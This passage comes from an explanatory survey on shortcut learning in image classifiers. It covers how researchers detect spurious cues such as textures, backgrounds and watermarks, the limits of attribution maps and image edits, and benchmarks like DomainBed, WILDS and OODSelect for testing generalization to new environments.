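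Suppose a developer wants to know whether a network will cope with drawings, which have outlines but little texture. A test that suppresses texture is closer to that change than one that shows a cat with elephant skin. The second test, where shape and texture conflict, is closer to a case like an animal with an unusual coat. Neither result describes a fixed property of convolutional networks.

### Frequency shortcuts

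An image can be written as a sum of wave patterns with different spacings and directions, called its frequencies. Widely spaced waves carry the broad layout and closely spaced ones the fine detail. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) looked for small sets of frequencies that alone are enough for a network to recognize a class. They call these frequency shortcuts. People can't easily spot them in the images, though most correspond to textures.

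For each class, the search works as follows:

1. Divide the frequencies into large blocks and draw many random selections, each with 60% of the blocks.
2. Filter training images of the class so that only the selected frequencies remain, and measure the network's loss on them.
3. Keep the selections with the lowest loss and repeat the search inside them with smaller blocks.

After six rounds, about 5% of the frequencies are left. Wang and colleagues then filter the test images the same way. If the network still recognizes more than a chosen share of a class's images, they count the class as subject to a shortcut. They tested two ResNets, a vision transformer and CCT (a transformer that includes convolutions), and found such classes in all four.

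The effect on accuracy depended on the test images. The networks generally did better on shortcut classes than on the others when tested on ImageNet-v2, a newer set of photographs collected by the same protocol as ImageNet, and on ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and weather effects. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and toys from 200 of the classes, they did worse on shortcut classes, although they had done better on them in ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes. This reversal is useful evidence because differences in difficulty between the classes could explain it only if they reversed too. On drawings, the networks scored about the same on both kinds of class.

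Wang and colleagues attribute this to texture, which survives in ImageNet-v2 and ImageNet-C but largely disappears in paintings and drawings. The same frequency patterns can therefore help a model on blurred photographs but act as shortcuts that hurt it on cartoons.

CCT had the strongest tendency to use frequency shortcuts, yet it was among the more robust networks. CCT and a ResNet-50 had similar accuracy on ImageNet (80.57% and 80.1%), but CCT did better on ImageNet-C (57.73% versus 48.85%). Wang and colleagues suggest that relying on simple patterns does no harm as long as the network also learns other features. The two networks also differ in design and training, so the comparison doesn't show that the frequency patterns helped.

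Wang and colleagues also describe frequency shortcuts as a cause of texture bias. Their test keeps one cue and removes everything else, so it measures whether that cue is enough to classify an image. A texture can be enough for some classes even if the network doesn't need it, so their results could be consistent with those of Burgert and colleagues.

The filter can also produce misleading results. At the strictest threshold, the only shortcut class was "window screen". A ResNet-18 recognized 66% of the original images in this class and 94% of the filtered ones, even though the filter had removed 95% of the frequencies. This may be because keeping so few frequencies leaves a regular, mesh-like pattern whatever the picture shows. Accuracy on window screens alone can't show whether this happened, so a test would need to apply the same filter to photographs of other things and count how many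 the network labels "window screen".

### Attribution maps as a source of suspects

Wang and colleagues' search finds candidate frequencies automatically, but the other edits require someone to suspect a cue first. Attribution maps can suggest cues to test. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced SpRAy, the clustering method that Delzer and Bender used to label groups. The paper's maps use layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a network's output score backwards through its layers and divides it among the pixels.

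In the Pascal VOC photo collection, about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a tag naming their source, and the heatmaps for one classifier highlighted that tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognized the horse, and when they added it to a picture of a car, the classifier labeled the car a horse. These edits established that the tag affected the classifier's output.

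Inspecting SpRAy's clusters by eye is difficult when the cue is spread out or invisible to people. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, replaced the inspection with a statistical comparison called OSCAR. It uses three networks:

- the audited network, for example one that predicts hair colour in CelebA
- an attribute network, which predicts the suspected cue, such as gender
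- a reference network, which predicts hair colour but learned from data in which gender and hair colour are roughly balanced

OSCAR divides each attribution map into tiles and ranks the tiles by importance within each image. A network's profile is the median rank of each tile over the test images. A regression then removes whatever the reference profile can predict from the profiles of the audited network and the attribute network, here the gender network. A high correlation between the two remainders means that the audited network relies on the same parts of the image as the gender network, beyond what the hair-colour task explains. The product of a tile's two standardized remainders gives its contribution to the correlation, so the method can also map where the overlap occurs.

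When only 50 of 10,000 training images broke the link between hair colour and gender, the correlation for a ResNet-50 was 0.96. It fell as Achara and colleagues added more exceptions and eventually became negative. But a simple classifier could read gender from the network's internal features about equally well with 25 exceptions in each rare group (AUC 0.982, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) and with balanced data (0.972). This is another case in which a network encodes a cue whether or not it uses it much.

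Achara and colleagues describe OSCAR's evidence as correlational. They also intervened in the networks. Just before the last layer, they reduced the weight of regions that the maps linked to the attribute and increased the weight of regions linked to the task. As a control, they moved the same weights to other places in the image.

| Network and images | Worst group, unchanged | Worst group, weights from the maps | Worst group, moved weights (average) |
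|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| InceptionV3, CelebA | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| ResNet-50, chest X-rays | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| InceptionV3, chest X-rays | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

The location of the weights clearly mattered for the ResNet-50 on CelebA. On chest X-rays the changes were small, and one went in the wrong direction. Achara and colleagues suggest that the evidence for the disease appears in different places in different X-rays. They chose the strength of the weights by searching on part of the balanced test set and scored the results on the rest, so an auditor would need some images from the rare groups to repeat the search.

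A single map for a whole dataset can hide cues that matter only in some images. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, therefore compute a contribution map for each image and sort the maps into recurring patterns, eight per dataset in the main experiments. Of the ten most typical images in one CelebA pattern, nine showed men and eight showed blond people, and the network misclassified nine of the ten. The researchers also used the patterns to find errors in new images. They measured each pattern's error rate on half of the test set, then used those rates to pick the 20% of images in the other half most likely to be misclassified. These contained well over 20% of that half's errors.

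Masking 32 of the 256 tiles in each image produced less clear results. Masking the tiles that the maps linked to the task reduced accuracy more than masking random tiles in all but one combination of dataset and network. Masking tiles linked to the shortcut had weaker effects, often leaving accuracy unchanged or higher. It shrank the gap between the best and worst groups in some cases and widened it in others, including on Waterbirds. A correct map of a diffuse cue such as water may still fail this test, because masking an eighth of the image leaves most of the water visible.

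Maps can also come from removing pieces of the input directly. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, use the fact that a vision transformer can run with some of its tiles, called tokens, missing. The network in their main description uses 196 tokens. They remove one at a time and record how far the network's confidence in the correct class falls, which is that token's influence. Then they compare tokens inside and outside a box drawn around the object:

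A-TSI = average influence outside the box / average influence inside

M-TSI = highest influence outside the box / highest influence inside

A value above 1 means the surroundings had more influence than the object. Suppose the average influence is 0.004 outside the box and 0.010 inside, so A-TSI is 0.4. If one outside token contains a watermark with an influence of 0.45, and the most influential token on the object has 0.30, M-TSI is 1.5. A-TSI stays below 1 because the watermark covers only one of many background tokens.

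On ImageNet, networks with the same architecture but different training differed substantially in these scores. In some classes, several networks relied on something outside the box, such as a watermark, for many images. Kang and colleagues warn that the box is only a stand-in for the core feature and can be wrong when an image contains a second object or has an inconsistent label. Removing one token at a time also misses cues that repeat. If 100 tokens show grass, removing one leaves 99, so each may have almost no influence even if the network would fail without any grass.

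A map alone therefore cannot show that a cue is harmful. If it highlights the grass around a cow's legs, the network may be using the grass or the outline of the legs. Replacing the grass can distinguish between these. If the network's answer changes, the network relies on the grass, but how much harm this does depends on how often cows stand on something else where the network will be used.

### Two accurate classifiers that use different cues

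Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, compared two classifiers that detect eyeglasses in CelebA photographs. The first, a ResNet-50 with every part trained on CelebA, was 99.70% accurate. The second, SWAG, is a vision transformer trained on other images, with only a small final part trained on CelebA. It was 99.17% accurate.

Chen and colleagues edited faces with StyleGAN, an image generator with 9,088 internal controls, many of which change mainly one visible attribute, such as lighting or eyebrow shape. Their method, DETECT, generates a face and calculates which controls most affect the classifier's output score. It changes each of these in the direction that lowers the score and calls the control influential if the score drops by more than 40%. DETECT then uses a vision-language model, a program that answers questions about pictures,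 to check whether the glasses changed between the original and edited faces. If they did not, it counts the control as spurious.

| | ResNet-50 | SWAG |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on real photographs | 99.70% | 99.17% |
| Influential controls that changed the glasses | 68 | 39 |
| Influential controls that changed something else | 36 | 56 |
| Share that changed the glasses | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Influential edits that changed the glasses | 329 | 55 |
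| Influential edits that changed something else | 86 | 113 |

The cues differed in kind as well as number. The ResNet-50's spurious cues were details such as eyebrow height, clothing and the style of the frame. SWAG responded more to the width and contour of the face and the strength of the light. A developer who compared only the classifiers' accuracy would not see this difference.

SWAG's lower share in the fourth row comes largely from its weaker response to changes in the glasses. The ResNet-50 had 329 influential edits that changed the glasses, and SWAG had 55. The share exaggerates the difference in how the networks responded to other edits, since they had similar numbers of influential edits that left the glasses alone, 86 for the ResNet-50 and 113 for SWAG.

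A 40% drop in the score also may not change the classifier's answer, and DETECT looks for the direction that lowers the score most. If the classifier will only see well-lit portraits, a response to lighting may never matter. Chen and colleagues did not test the two networks on photographs from another source, so their results don't show which would fail more often there.

They also ran their own implementation of SpRAy on this task. The attribution maps formed a nearly continuous cloud without clear clusters, and they mostly highlighted the area around the glasses. That area includes the frame, eyebrows and shadows, so the maps could not separate the relevant cue from the spurious ones.

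### When the edit causes the error

Any accuracy drop in these experiments could also have occurred because the edited image was strange. Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment with grey backgrounds showed that unfamiliar scenery can lower accuracy by itself. Cut edges, grey boxes or noise may likewise lower the accuracy of a network trained on natural photographs, even if it did not rely on the region they replaced.

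Covering part of an image can add a misleading cue, a problem researchers call missingness bias. A network may treat a black square as an object or as a sign of some class. Kang and colleagues avoid this by removing tokens, which leaves nothing in their place. This works only for networks that accept missing pieces, whereas a convolutional network needs a value for every pixel. Achara and colleagues say that, for this reason, their own masking tests are not conclusive.

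An edit can also fail by leaving some of the cue behind. If a tester blacks out a bird to measure how well a model can classify the image from the background alone, the black area still has the outline of a bird. Xiao and colleagues therefore also made versions in which a rectangle covers the object, although the rectangle's proportions may still reveal a little about the object's shape.

Generated images avoid visible seams, but a generator learns which attributes go together in its training photographs, so adding glasses with StyleGAN may also alter the eyebrows or the shading. Chen and colleagues used controls that score 0.75 on a scale where 1 would mean that each control changes a single attribute. They count an edit as relevant whenever the glasses clearly change and ignore small side effects. This avoids wrongly labeling some edits as spurious, but it can also hide a model's real dependence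 on eyebrows when eyebrows and glasses change together.

An edit can lower accuracy simply by disrupting the image, and the most useful check for this is a control edit that is just as disruptive but leaves the cue in place. ImageNet-9 uses same-class backgrounds as its control, and OSCAR uses moved weights. Salient ImageNet has only a partial control, because its noise covers the object in one test and the surroundings in the other, and the two areas differ in size. For the watermark that Li and colleagues added to ImageNet photographs, a suitable control would be a mark of the same size and contrast with meaningless shapes in place of the characters. If both marks lowered accuracy equally, the drop would be little evidence that the model uses the watermark as a cue for cartons.

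The size of the effect of a background swap also depends on which scenes the tester pastes in. An adversarial search like the one behind the 88% figure finds combinations that may be rare or absent outside the laboratory, such as a fish in a concert hall. Testers who add or remove medical devices in chest X-rays must also choose which combinations to create. Unedited photographs from a new place contain only combinations that occur there, but so many things change at once that it is harder to tell which one caused an error.

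## Testing in new environments, and what comparing many models shows

Testers can include changes they did not choose by scoring the classifier on ordinary photographs from an environment that supplied no training data.

### Camera traps at new locations

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran this kind of test with images from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. Each camera's background hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the moment or the framing. Beery and colleagues randomly picked 20 locations in the American Southwest, with 57,868 images in total. Because the locations were all in one region, the same species appeared throughout, so the test concerns new backgrounds rather than new animals.

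They set aside nine locations for testing and one for validation. At the other ten, they trained on pictures from even days and used pictures from odd days as the ID test. Splitting the pictures at a single date would have added seasonal changes in plants and animals to the ID test.

The network was Inception-v3, pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives its error rates on pictures that contain an animal. The cameras take up to five frames per trigger, and the last row counts a sequence as correct if the network classifies at least one frame correctly.

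| Input | Error at training locations | Error at new locations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% | 22.0 points |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.4 points |
| Cropped, best frame of each sequence | 5.52% | 12.06% | 6.5 points |

The error more than doubled in every row, even though Beery and colleagues had used the spare location to choose a network they expected to do well in new places.

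The networks may have relied on the background. Each location had its own mix of species, so a network could learn to recognize the place and guess the animal from it. Cropping out most of the background halved the difference, but cropping also makes small or distant animals easier to see, which could help more at unfamiliar locations. The remaining 11-point difference may have come partly from the cameras, which differed in viewing angle and in whether they used infrared or a white flash. Beery and colleagues argued that changes in how common each species was did not explain the difference, because the overall mix was similar at the training and test locations. They also tried a training method meant to make a network's features look alike at every location, but it did not improve on the baseline.

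### DomainBed and WILDS

*Domain generalization* is the attempt to do well in unseen environments. By 2020 researchers had proposed dozens of training methods for it, but they had tested them on different datasets, with different networks and different ways of choosing the settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) therefore introduced DomainBed, a common test bench with seven datasets and nine methods, including ERM and IRM. The datasets include a version of Terra Incognita with four locations and ten kinds of animal, and PACS, which shows seven kinds of object in photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches.

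DomainBed hides one environment, trains on the others, tests on the hidden one, and then repeats this for each environment in turn. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and hidden environment and ran the whole study three times, which took 45,900 networks. They compared three ways of choosing among the 20 combinations:

- by accuracy on held-out images from the training environments
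- by accuracy on a training environment that the network had not seen, leaving out each one in turn
- by accuracy on images from the test environment, which they call an oracle because a developer would not have those images

| Choice of settings | ERM, seven datasets | Best method, seven datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images | 67.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
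| Left-out environment | 63.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Oracle | 68.9% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three rules for choosing settings. On Terra Incognita, with settings chosen on held-out images, ERM scored 47.2% and the best method 49.3%, with a standard error of 1.4 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ERM networks also exceeded the best published averages on four datasets, scoring 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS, for example. They suspect the gains came from a larger network, more varied alterations of the training images and careful tuning, and say the other methods might also improve with the same treatment.

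The last two columns show how much the results depend on the way settings are chosen. With the oracle, IRM beat ERM by 11.7 points on Colored MNIST. When settings were chosen using held-out images from the training environments, the advantage vanished, because a network that relies on colour scores well on those images.

An average can also hide a failure in one environment. Salaudeen and Koyejo found that standard methods were accurate in the two Colored MNIST environments where colour usually agrees with the label but did badly in the one where it usually doesn't. A network that scored 73%, 73% and 10% in these environments would average 52%, the same as ERM's figure in the table.

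ERM may tie with its rivals because the rivals do not work, or because the datasets give them little to fix. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz raise the second possibility. They ask why a network trained on photographs should be able to classify cartoons, and they note that anyone who needed to classify cartoons would label a few. In Ye and colleagues' terms, PACS shows mainly diversity shift, so a method that removes unstable correlations has no particular advantage there. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) gives a similar explanation based on theory. Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST each have a simple cue that changes strongly, which suits methods that use groups or environments. The shifts in DomainBed's other datasets tend to be subtle and spread over many features, so these methods should be less likely to succeed on them.

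The WILDS collection, from Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), addresses the complaint about realism by using data from real applications. Its Camelyon17 dataset tests whether a network can tell if a patch of lymph-node tissue contains a tumour. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes the training images as coming from three hospitals and the test images from a fourth, so a network that relies on traces of one hospital's staining or sample collection may lose accuracy. Other WILDS datasets contain satellite images, camera-trap photos and online comments. Specialized methods have not consistently beaten ERM on WILDS either.

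### Test environments that the pretraining already covered

A test on an unseen environment is only valid if the network has not already seen similar images. Most of these networks start from weights pretrained on ImageNet or on web images, which the usual definition of the task does not mention. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) treats this as a leak of test information. In PACS, for example, a tester can hold out the photographs and train on paintings, cartoons and sketches, but a network pretrained on ImageNet has already learned from more than a million photographs.

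DomainBed's ERM scores for PACS fit this explanation. They were 97.8% when the hidden environment was photographs, 88.1% for art paintings, 79.1% for sketches and 78.0% for cartoons. But photographs may also be easier to classify, so the scores don't prove a leak. Training from random weights would be the cleanest remedy, but PACS and similar datasets are too small for that, and few developers would work that way. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* recommends starting from weights produced by self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns from images without labels, because there was less leakage with these weights in its experiments.

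Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, split DomainBed's test images by how closely a pretrained model already matched each image to the name of its class. They called the well-matched images DomainBed-IP (in-pretraining) and the others DomainBed-OOP (out-of-pretraining). Recent methods did very well on DomainBed-IP, but every method they tested struggled on DomainBed-OOP. Much of the apparent progress on DomainBed may therefore come from better pretraining.

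The split sorts images by how well the pretrained model handles them, not by whether they or similar images were in the pretraining data. The out-of-pretraining part will therefore also include images that are hard for other reasons. A low score on that part is better evidence that fine-tuning adds little to the pretrained weights than that a network uses a shortcut.

### Accuracy on the line

Testers can also compare ID and OOD accuracy across many models. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) and *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found a strong positive correlation between the two. The second study found this on variants of ImageNet and of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and on satellite images, wildlife pictures and a synthetic task about the pose of objects.

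A formal version of accuracy on the line requires one number a and a small tolerance ε such that, for every model,

| probit(ID accuracy) − a × probit(OOD accuracy) | ≤ ε

The probit function converts an accuracy into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. This spreads out very accurate models, which would otherwise crowd together near 100%. If the slope a is positive, models with higher ID accuracy also tend to have higher OOD accuracy. If it is negative, they tend to have lower OOD accuracy, a pattern called *accuracy on the inverse line*. Researchers usually summarize the relation with the Pearson correlation R between the two converted accuracies, which is 1 for a perfect rising line, −1 for a perfect falling line and 0 for no linear relation.

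Many researchers took the rising line as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. If models differed mainly in how much they used a harmful shortcut, those with higher ID accuracy would have lower OOD accuracy, and the line would fall. It usually rises, so models seem to differ mostly in skills that carry over to new environments.

This argument doesn't account for shortcuts that all the models share. Suppose every classifier of cows and camels relies on the ground in the 30% of photographs where the animal is far away, and on the animal in the rest. The ground indicates the correct animal 95% of the time in the training region and 5% of the time in the test region. The classifiers differ only in how often they recognize nearby animals.

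| Accuracy on nearby animals | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84.5% | 57.5% |
| 95% | 95.0% | 68.0% |

The better ID classifier is also the better OOD classifier, and classifiers of intermediate skill would lie on the same rising line. Yet they all use the ground and lose 27 points because of it. The slope of the line depends on how models differ from one another, so a shortcut they all share lowers the whole line without tilting it. A lower line could equally mean that the new images are harder.

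### Models and data that break the pattern

The choice of models therefore matters. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared a more varied selection of models than earlier studies had. On some real datasets, they found other patterns, including OOD accuracy falling as ID accuracy rose. They argue that earlier studies could miss these patterns because the models they compared were too similar. A developer who always keeps the model with the best ID accuracy would then sometimes discard the best OOD model.

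*Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) showed that wrong labels combined with many irrelevant features can also be enough to reverse the line, so that models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy. To fit a wrong label, a network has to give weight to features unrelated to the class. These weights may do little damage on ID images but a lot once the irrelevant features change. Larger training sets did not fix this. A falling line can therefore come from memorizing mislabelled images as well as from relying on an easy cue such as a background.

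### When a test environment can expose a shortcut

Even with varied models, a test environment may not penalize the shortcut. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a change of environment to expose reliance on spurious features. An earlier version, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024), describes one such condition, that the non-causal correlation reverses in the new environment or its signal becomes weak enough compared with the noise.

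The coloured digits show why changing the environment is not always enough to reveal a shortcut. Colour agrees with the label 85% of the time on average in training, while shape agrees with it 75% of the time in every environment. The table compares a rule that uses only colour with one that uses only shape in several test environments. The last column covers networks that follow colour on some share of images and shape on the rest, and gives the points of OOD accuracy they gain for each extra point of ID accuracy.

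| Colour agrees with label in test | Colour rule | Shape rule | OOD points per ID point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 75% | +0.5 |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 60% | 60% | 75% | −1.5 |
| 10% | 10% | 75% | −6.5 |

A network that switches completely from shape to colour gains 10 points of ID accuracy. If colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in the new environment, the switch also adds 5 points of OOD accuracy. The networks then lie on a rising line, and the one with the strongest shortcut ranks first in the test, even though the correlation has weakened. If colour agrees with the label only 60% of the time, the switch lowers OOD accuracy by 15 points and the line falls. This happens whenever the shortcut becomes less predictive than the core feature, even if the correlation has not reversed.

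The same arithmetic applies to the environments a developer trains on. Salaudeen and Koyejo added a training environment to Colored MNIST and tested on the one where colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time. When colour agreed with the label 70% of the time in the added environment, test accuracy remained far below accuracy elsewhere. When it agreed 20% of the time, the gap shrank to a few points. If the environments are equal in size, adding the 70% environment leaves average agreement at 80%, so colour remains a better rule than shape. Adding the 20% environment lowers the average to 63%, which makes shape the better rule, even for ERM.

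Salaudeen and colleagues then audited datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found that most still show accuracy on the line. They call these datasets misspecified for measuring robustness to spurious correlations, because a model that uses every correlation in the training data can still do well on them. They list the few datasets that pass and suggest looking for natural interventions, events such as a pandemic that change correlations without a researcher's involvement. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), they advise developers to prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line, to avoid averaging over datasets, and to choose models by tests that match the intended use.

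If this diagnosis is right, ERM ties with the specialized methods in DomainBed because the shortcuts those methods remove still help in the test environments. But a rising line alone does not show that a dataset is misspecified. In the distant-animals example, the test region reversed the ground cue almost completely, and the line still rose because all the classifiers used the cue equally. An audit based on the line needs models that differ in how much they use the suspected shortcut.

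Whether the benchmark is misspecified also depends on its purpose. It ranks the models correctly for a developer whose real environments all resemble the one with 80% agreement.

### OODSelect: searching inside the test set

A test environment that looks harmless on average may still contain many images on which a shortcut fails. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method for finding such images. In a hypothetical example of how an average can conceal them, network B has higher ID accuracy than network A, and both classify 100 OOD images.

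| | ID accuracy | 70 images | Other 30 images | All 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 80% | 42 correct (60%) | 18 correct (60%) | 60% |
| Network B | 90% | 56 correct (80%) | 15 correct (50%) | 71% |

Network B is better overall and worse on the 30 images. OODSelect tries to find such a subset without being told what the images have in common. It works as follows:

1. Train a large number of varied networks on the same ID training data.
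2. Measure each network's accuracy on ID test images, and record for every OOD image whether the network got it right.
3. Fix a subset size S, and search for the S OOD images that make the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on those images as low as possible.

There are far too many possible subsets to try them all. The search therefore gives each image j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to

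minimize R(ID accuracy, accuracy on the weighted images) + λ × (S − Σ sⱼ)²

The second term penalizes weights that do not add up to S, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Only the choice of OOD images changes, while the networks and their ID accuracies stay the same.

Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 944 and 4,200 networks for each image dataset, from older convolutional networks to vision transformers, with different settings and pretraining. Earlier studies of accuracy on the line typically used tens of models per dataset. Salaudeen's team kept adding networks until one more changed the overall correlation by less than 1%, then added many more. The largest dataset took 350 hours on a single graphics processor. The table gives the largest subset they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, their threshold for a falling line.

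| Dataset | OOD environment | Networks | OOD images | Largest subset with a falling line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | MIMIC-CXR, from one institution | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Camelyon17 | hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Camelyon17 | hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| VLCS (five kinds of object, four photo collections) | LabelMe collection | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
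| Terra Incognita | location 46 | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| PACS | sketches | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

The size of the subset varies a great deal. On PACS, the correlation over all the sketches was 0.81, and it turned negative only in very small subsets, which Salaudeen and colleagues say may not be informative. The need for such small subsets fits the view that sketches differ from photographs mainly in diversity and contain few misleading cues.

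The X-ray result is the strongest. The networks learned from four X-ray collections to tell images with any abnormal finding from images with none, and a fifth collection was the OOD test. Over all 71,433 test images, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86. Over the selected 55,000, it was −0.60 in the main result. A separate estimate from resampled data gave −0.46, with a standard error of 0.14. So on about three quarters of the images, networks with higher ID accuracy tended to do worse.

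Salaudeen and colleagues compared OODSelect with two controls of the same size: randomly chosen images, and the images that the networks misclassified most often. The table gives some of the correlations from the separate estimate.

| Images in subset | OODSelect | Random | Most misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.93 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | −0.99 | 0.84 | −0.37 |
| 30,000 | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
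| 50,000 | −0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 55,000 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 | −0.02 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The correlation stayed positive in random subsets, so a smaller sample alone does not reverse it. A third selection rule, tested across the datasets, chose the OOD images that a CLIP model placed farthest from the training images. These images also often gave positive correlations, so the images that reverse the correlation are not simply those least similar to the training images.

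### Does the selection manufacture the result?

Any search for images that lower a correlation will find some that do so by chance. Even if each network's errors were random, the search could pick images that the networks with high ID accuracy happened to get wrong and the others happened to get right. This would produce a strong but meaningless negative correlation.

Salaudeen and colleagues dealt with this by dividing the networks instead of the images. They used 60% of the networks to select the images, 20% to choose among versions of the selection, and the remaining 20% to calculate the final correlations. If the selection had only exploited chance errors in the first group, those errors would not recur in the held-out networks, and the correlation there should be close to that of a random subset. A correlation of −0.99 on new networks means that the selected images have some property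 that affects networks consistently.

The new networks are still very similar to the old ones. A ResNet-50 and a ResNet-152 share a design and the same training images, and they may make the same mistakes for that reason. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with each family of networks on only one side of the split, so that ResNets, for instance, were used either to select the images or to test them, but never both. The correlations became weaker, though the researchers say their conclusions held. This is what one would expect if part of the effect is specific to a particular design, since different designs may pick up different shortcuts.

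The effect repeats in the held-out networks, but this doesn't show that a shortcut causes it, because wrong labels could produce the same pattern. In a task with two classes, a network that classifies 95% of images correctly will match a wrong label 5% of the time, and one that classifies 70% correctly will match it 30% of the time. The more accurate network would therefore score lower on a subset of mislabelled images, and the same would happen with any new set of networks.

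The control with the most misclassified images only partly rules out general difficulty of this kind. Its correlation was exactly 0.00 for every subset of up to 1,000 X-rays, presumably because every network got all of those images wrong, so the scores did not vary. For subsets of 2,500 to 10,000 images, its correlations were negative, between −0.30 and −0.44.

Label errors are probably not the whole explanation. It is hard to believe that most of 55,000 X-rays have the wrong label. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models without further training, and on the X-ray subset the correlation between their ID accuracy and their accuracy on the selected images was 0.94. If most of the subset's labels were wrong, the better vision-language models should have scored lower on it too. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence that such models resist shortcuts,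 because both sets of images may be new to the models, or both may have been in their training data.

The best evidence for a shortcut would be a recognizable property that the selected images share. In Terra Incognita, the selected pictures include bobcats that are partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the excluded ones show centred bobcats in daylight, like the training data. Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subset for each size independently, yet the subsets overlapped more than arbitrary ones would. In the X-rays, the selected images differed from the rest in the patients' sex and race and in how often they showed medical devices. The share with no finding was almost unchanged (39% compared with 38%), so the search had not simply picked one class.

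Salaudeen and colleagues also report that a label for certain conditions of the lung's lining was more common in the selected X-rays, at 68% compared with 61% overall. These two figures need caution because an X-ray with such a condition can't also have no finding, yet the 68% and the 39% with no finding add up to more than 100%. The percentages must refer to different sets of images. Salaudeen and colleagues had less success using language models to describe the subsets automatically. The models produced descriptions such as "motion blur" for Terra Incognita, but the researchers judged the results neither consistent nor robust.

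A correlation also doesn't show the size of the loss. An R of −0.99 means accuracy on the subset falls very consistently as ID accuracy rises, but the fall could be half a point or 20 points. Some networks were near or below chance on the selected images in Terra Incognita, while all of them stayed above chance on Camelyon17. A hospital would need to know the accuracy on the affected patients as well as the direction of the trend.

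Some researchers hold that a correlation that works in aggregate is not spurious. For them, networks with higher ID accuracy are better on the whole X-ray collection, and it doesn't matter if they are worse on some of the images. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that real-world test data may contain the same biases as the training data, such as a link between occupation and gender. A model that uses the link then does well on average but fails the people who don't fit it. Their conference abstract claims only that the rising line "can be" a product of pooling different kinds of images. The evidence supports this better than the claim that it usually is, since the subset of images on which networks with higher ID accuracy do worse was large for X-rays and almost absent for PACS.

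### Predicting accuracy without labels

All the tests in this section need labelled images from the new environment, but developers often have only unlabelled ones. Several methods try to estimate a model's accuracy from these. The simplest averages the model's confidence, so a mean confidence of 85% gives an estimate of 85% accuracy. Others count the images on which the model's confidence exceeds a threshold, or measure how often separately trained networks agree. If accuracy on the line holds, a developer can also fit the line on labelled environments and use it to estimate a model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy.

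*ODP-Bench* (2025) compares such prediction methods on common OOD datasets. They fail under conditions that include strong spurious correlations, as the coloured digits illustrate. A network that uses only colour learns to give its answers 85% confidence, because they are right 85% of the time in training. In the environment where colour agrees with the label 10% of the time, half of the digits are still red and half green, so the network gives the same mix of answers with the same confidence. The predicted accuracy is still 85%, but the true accuracy is 10%. No method that uses only this network's outputs can distinguish the two environments.

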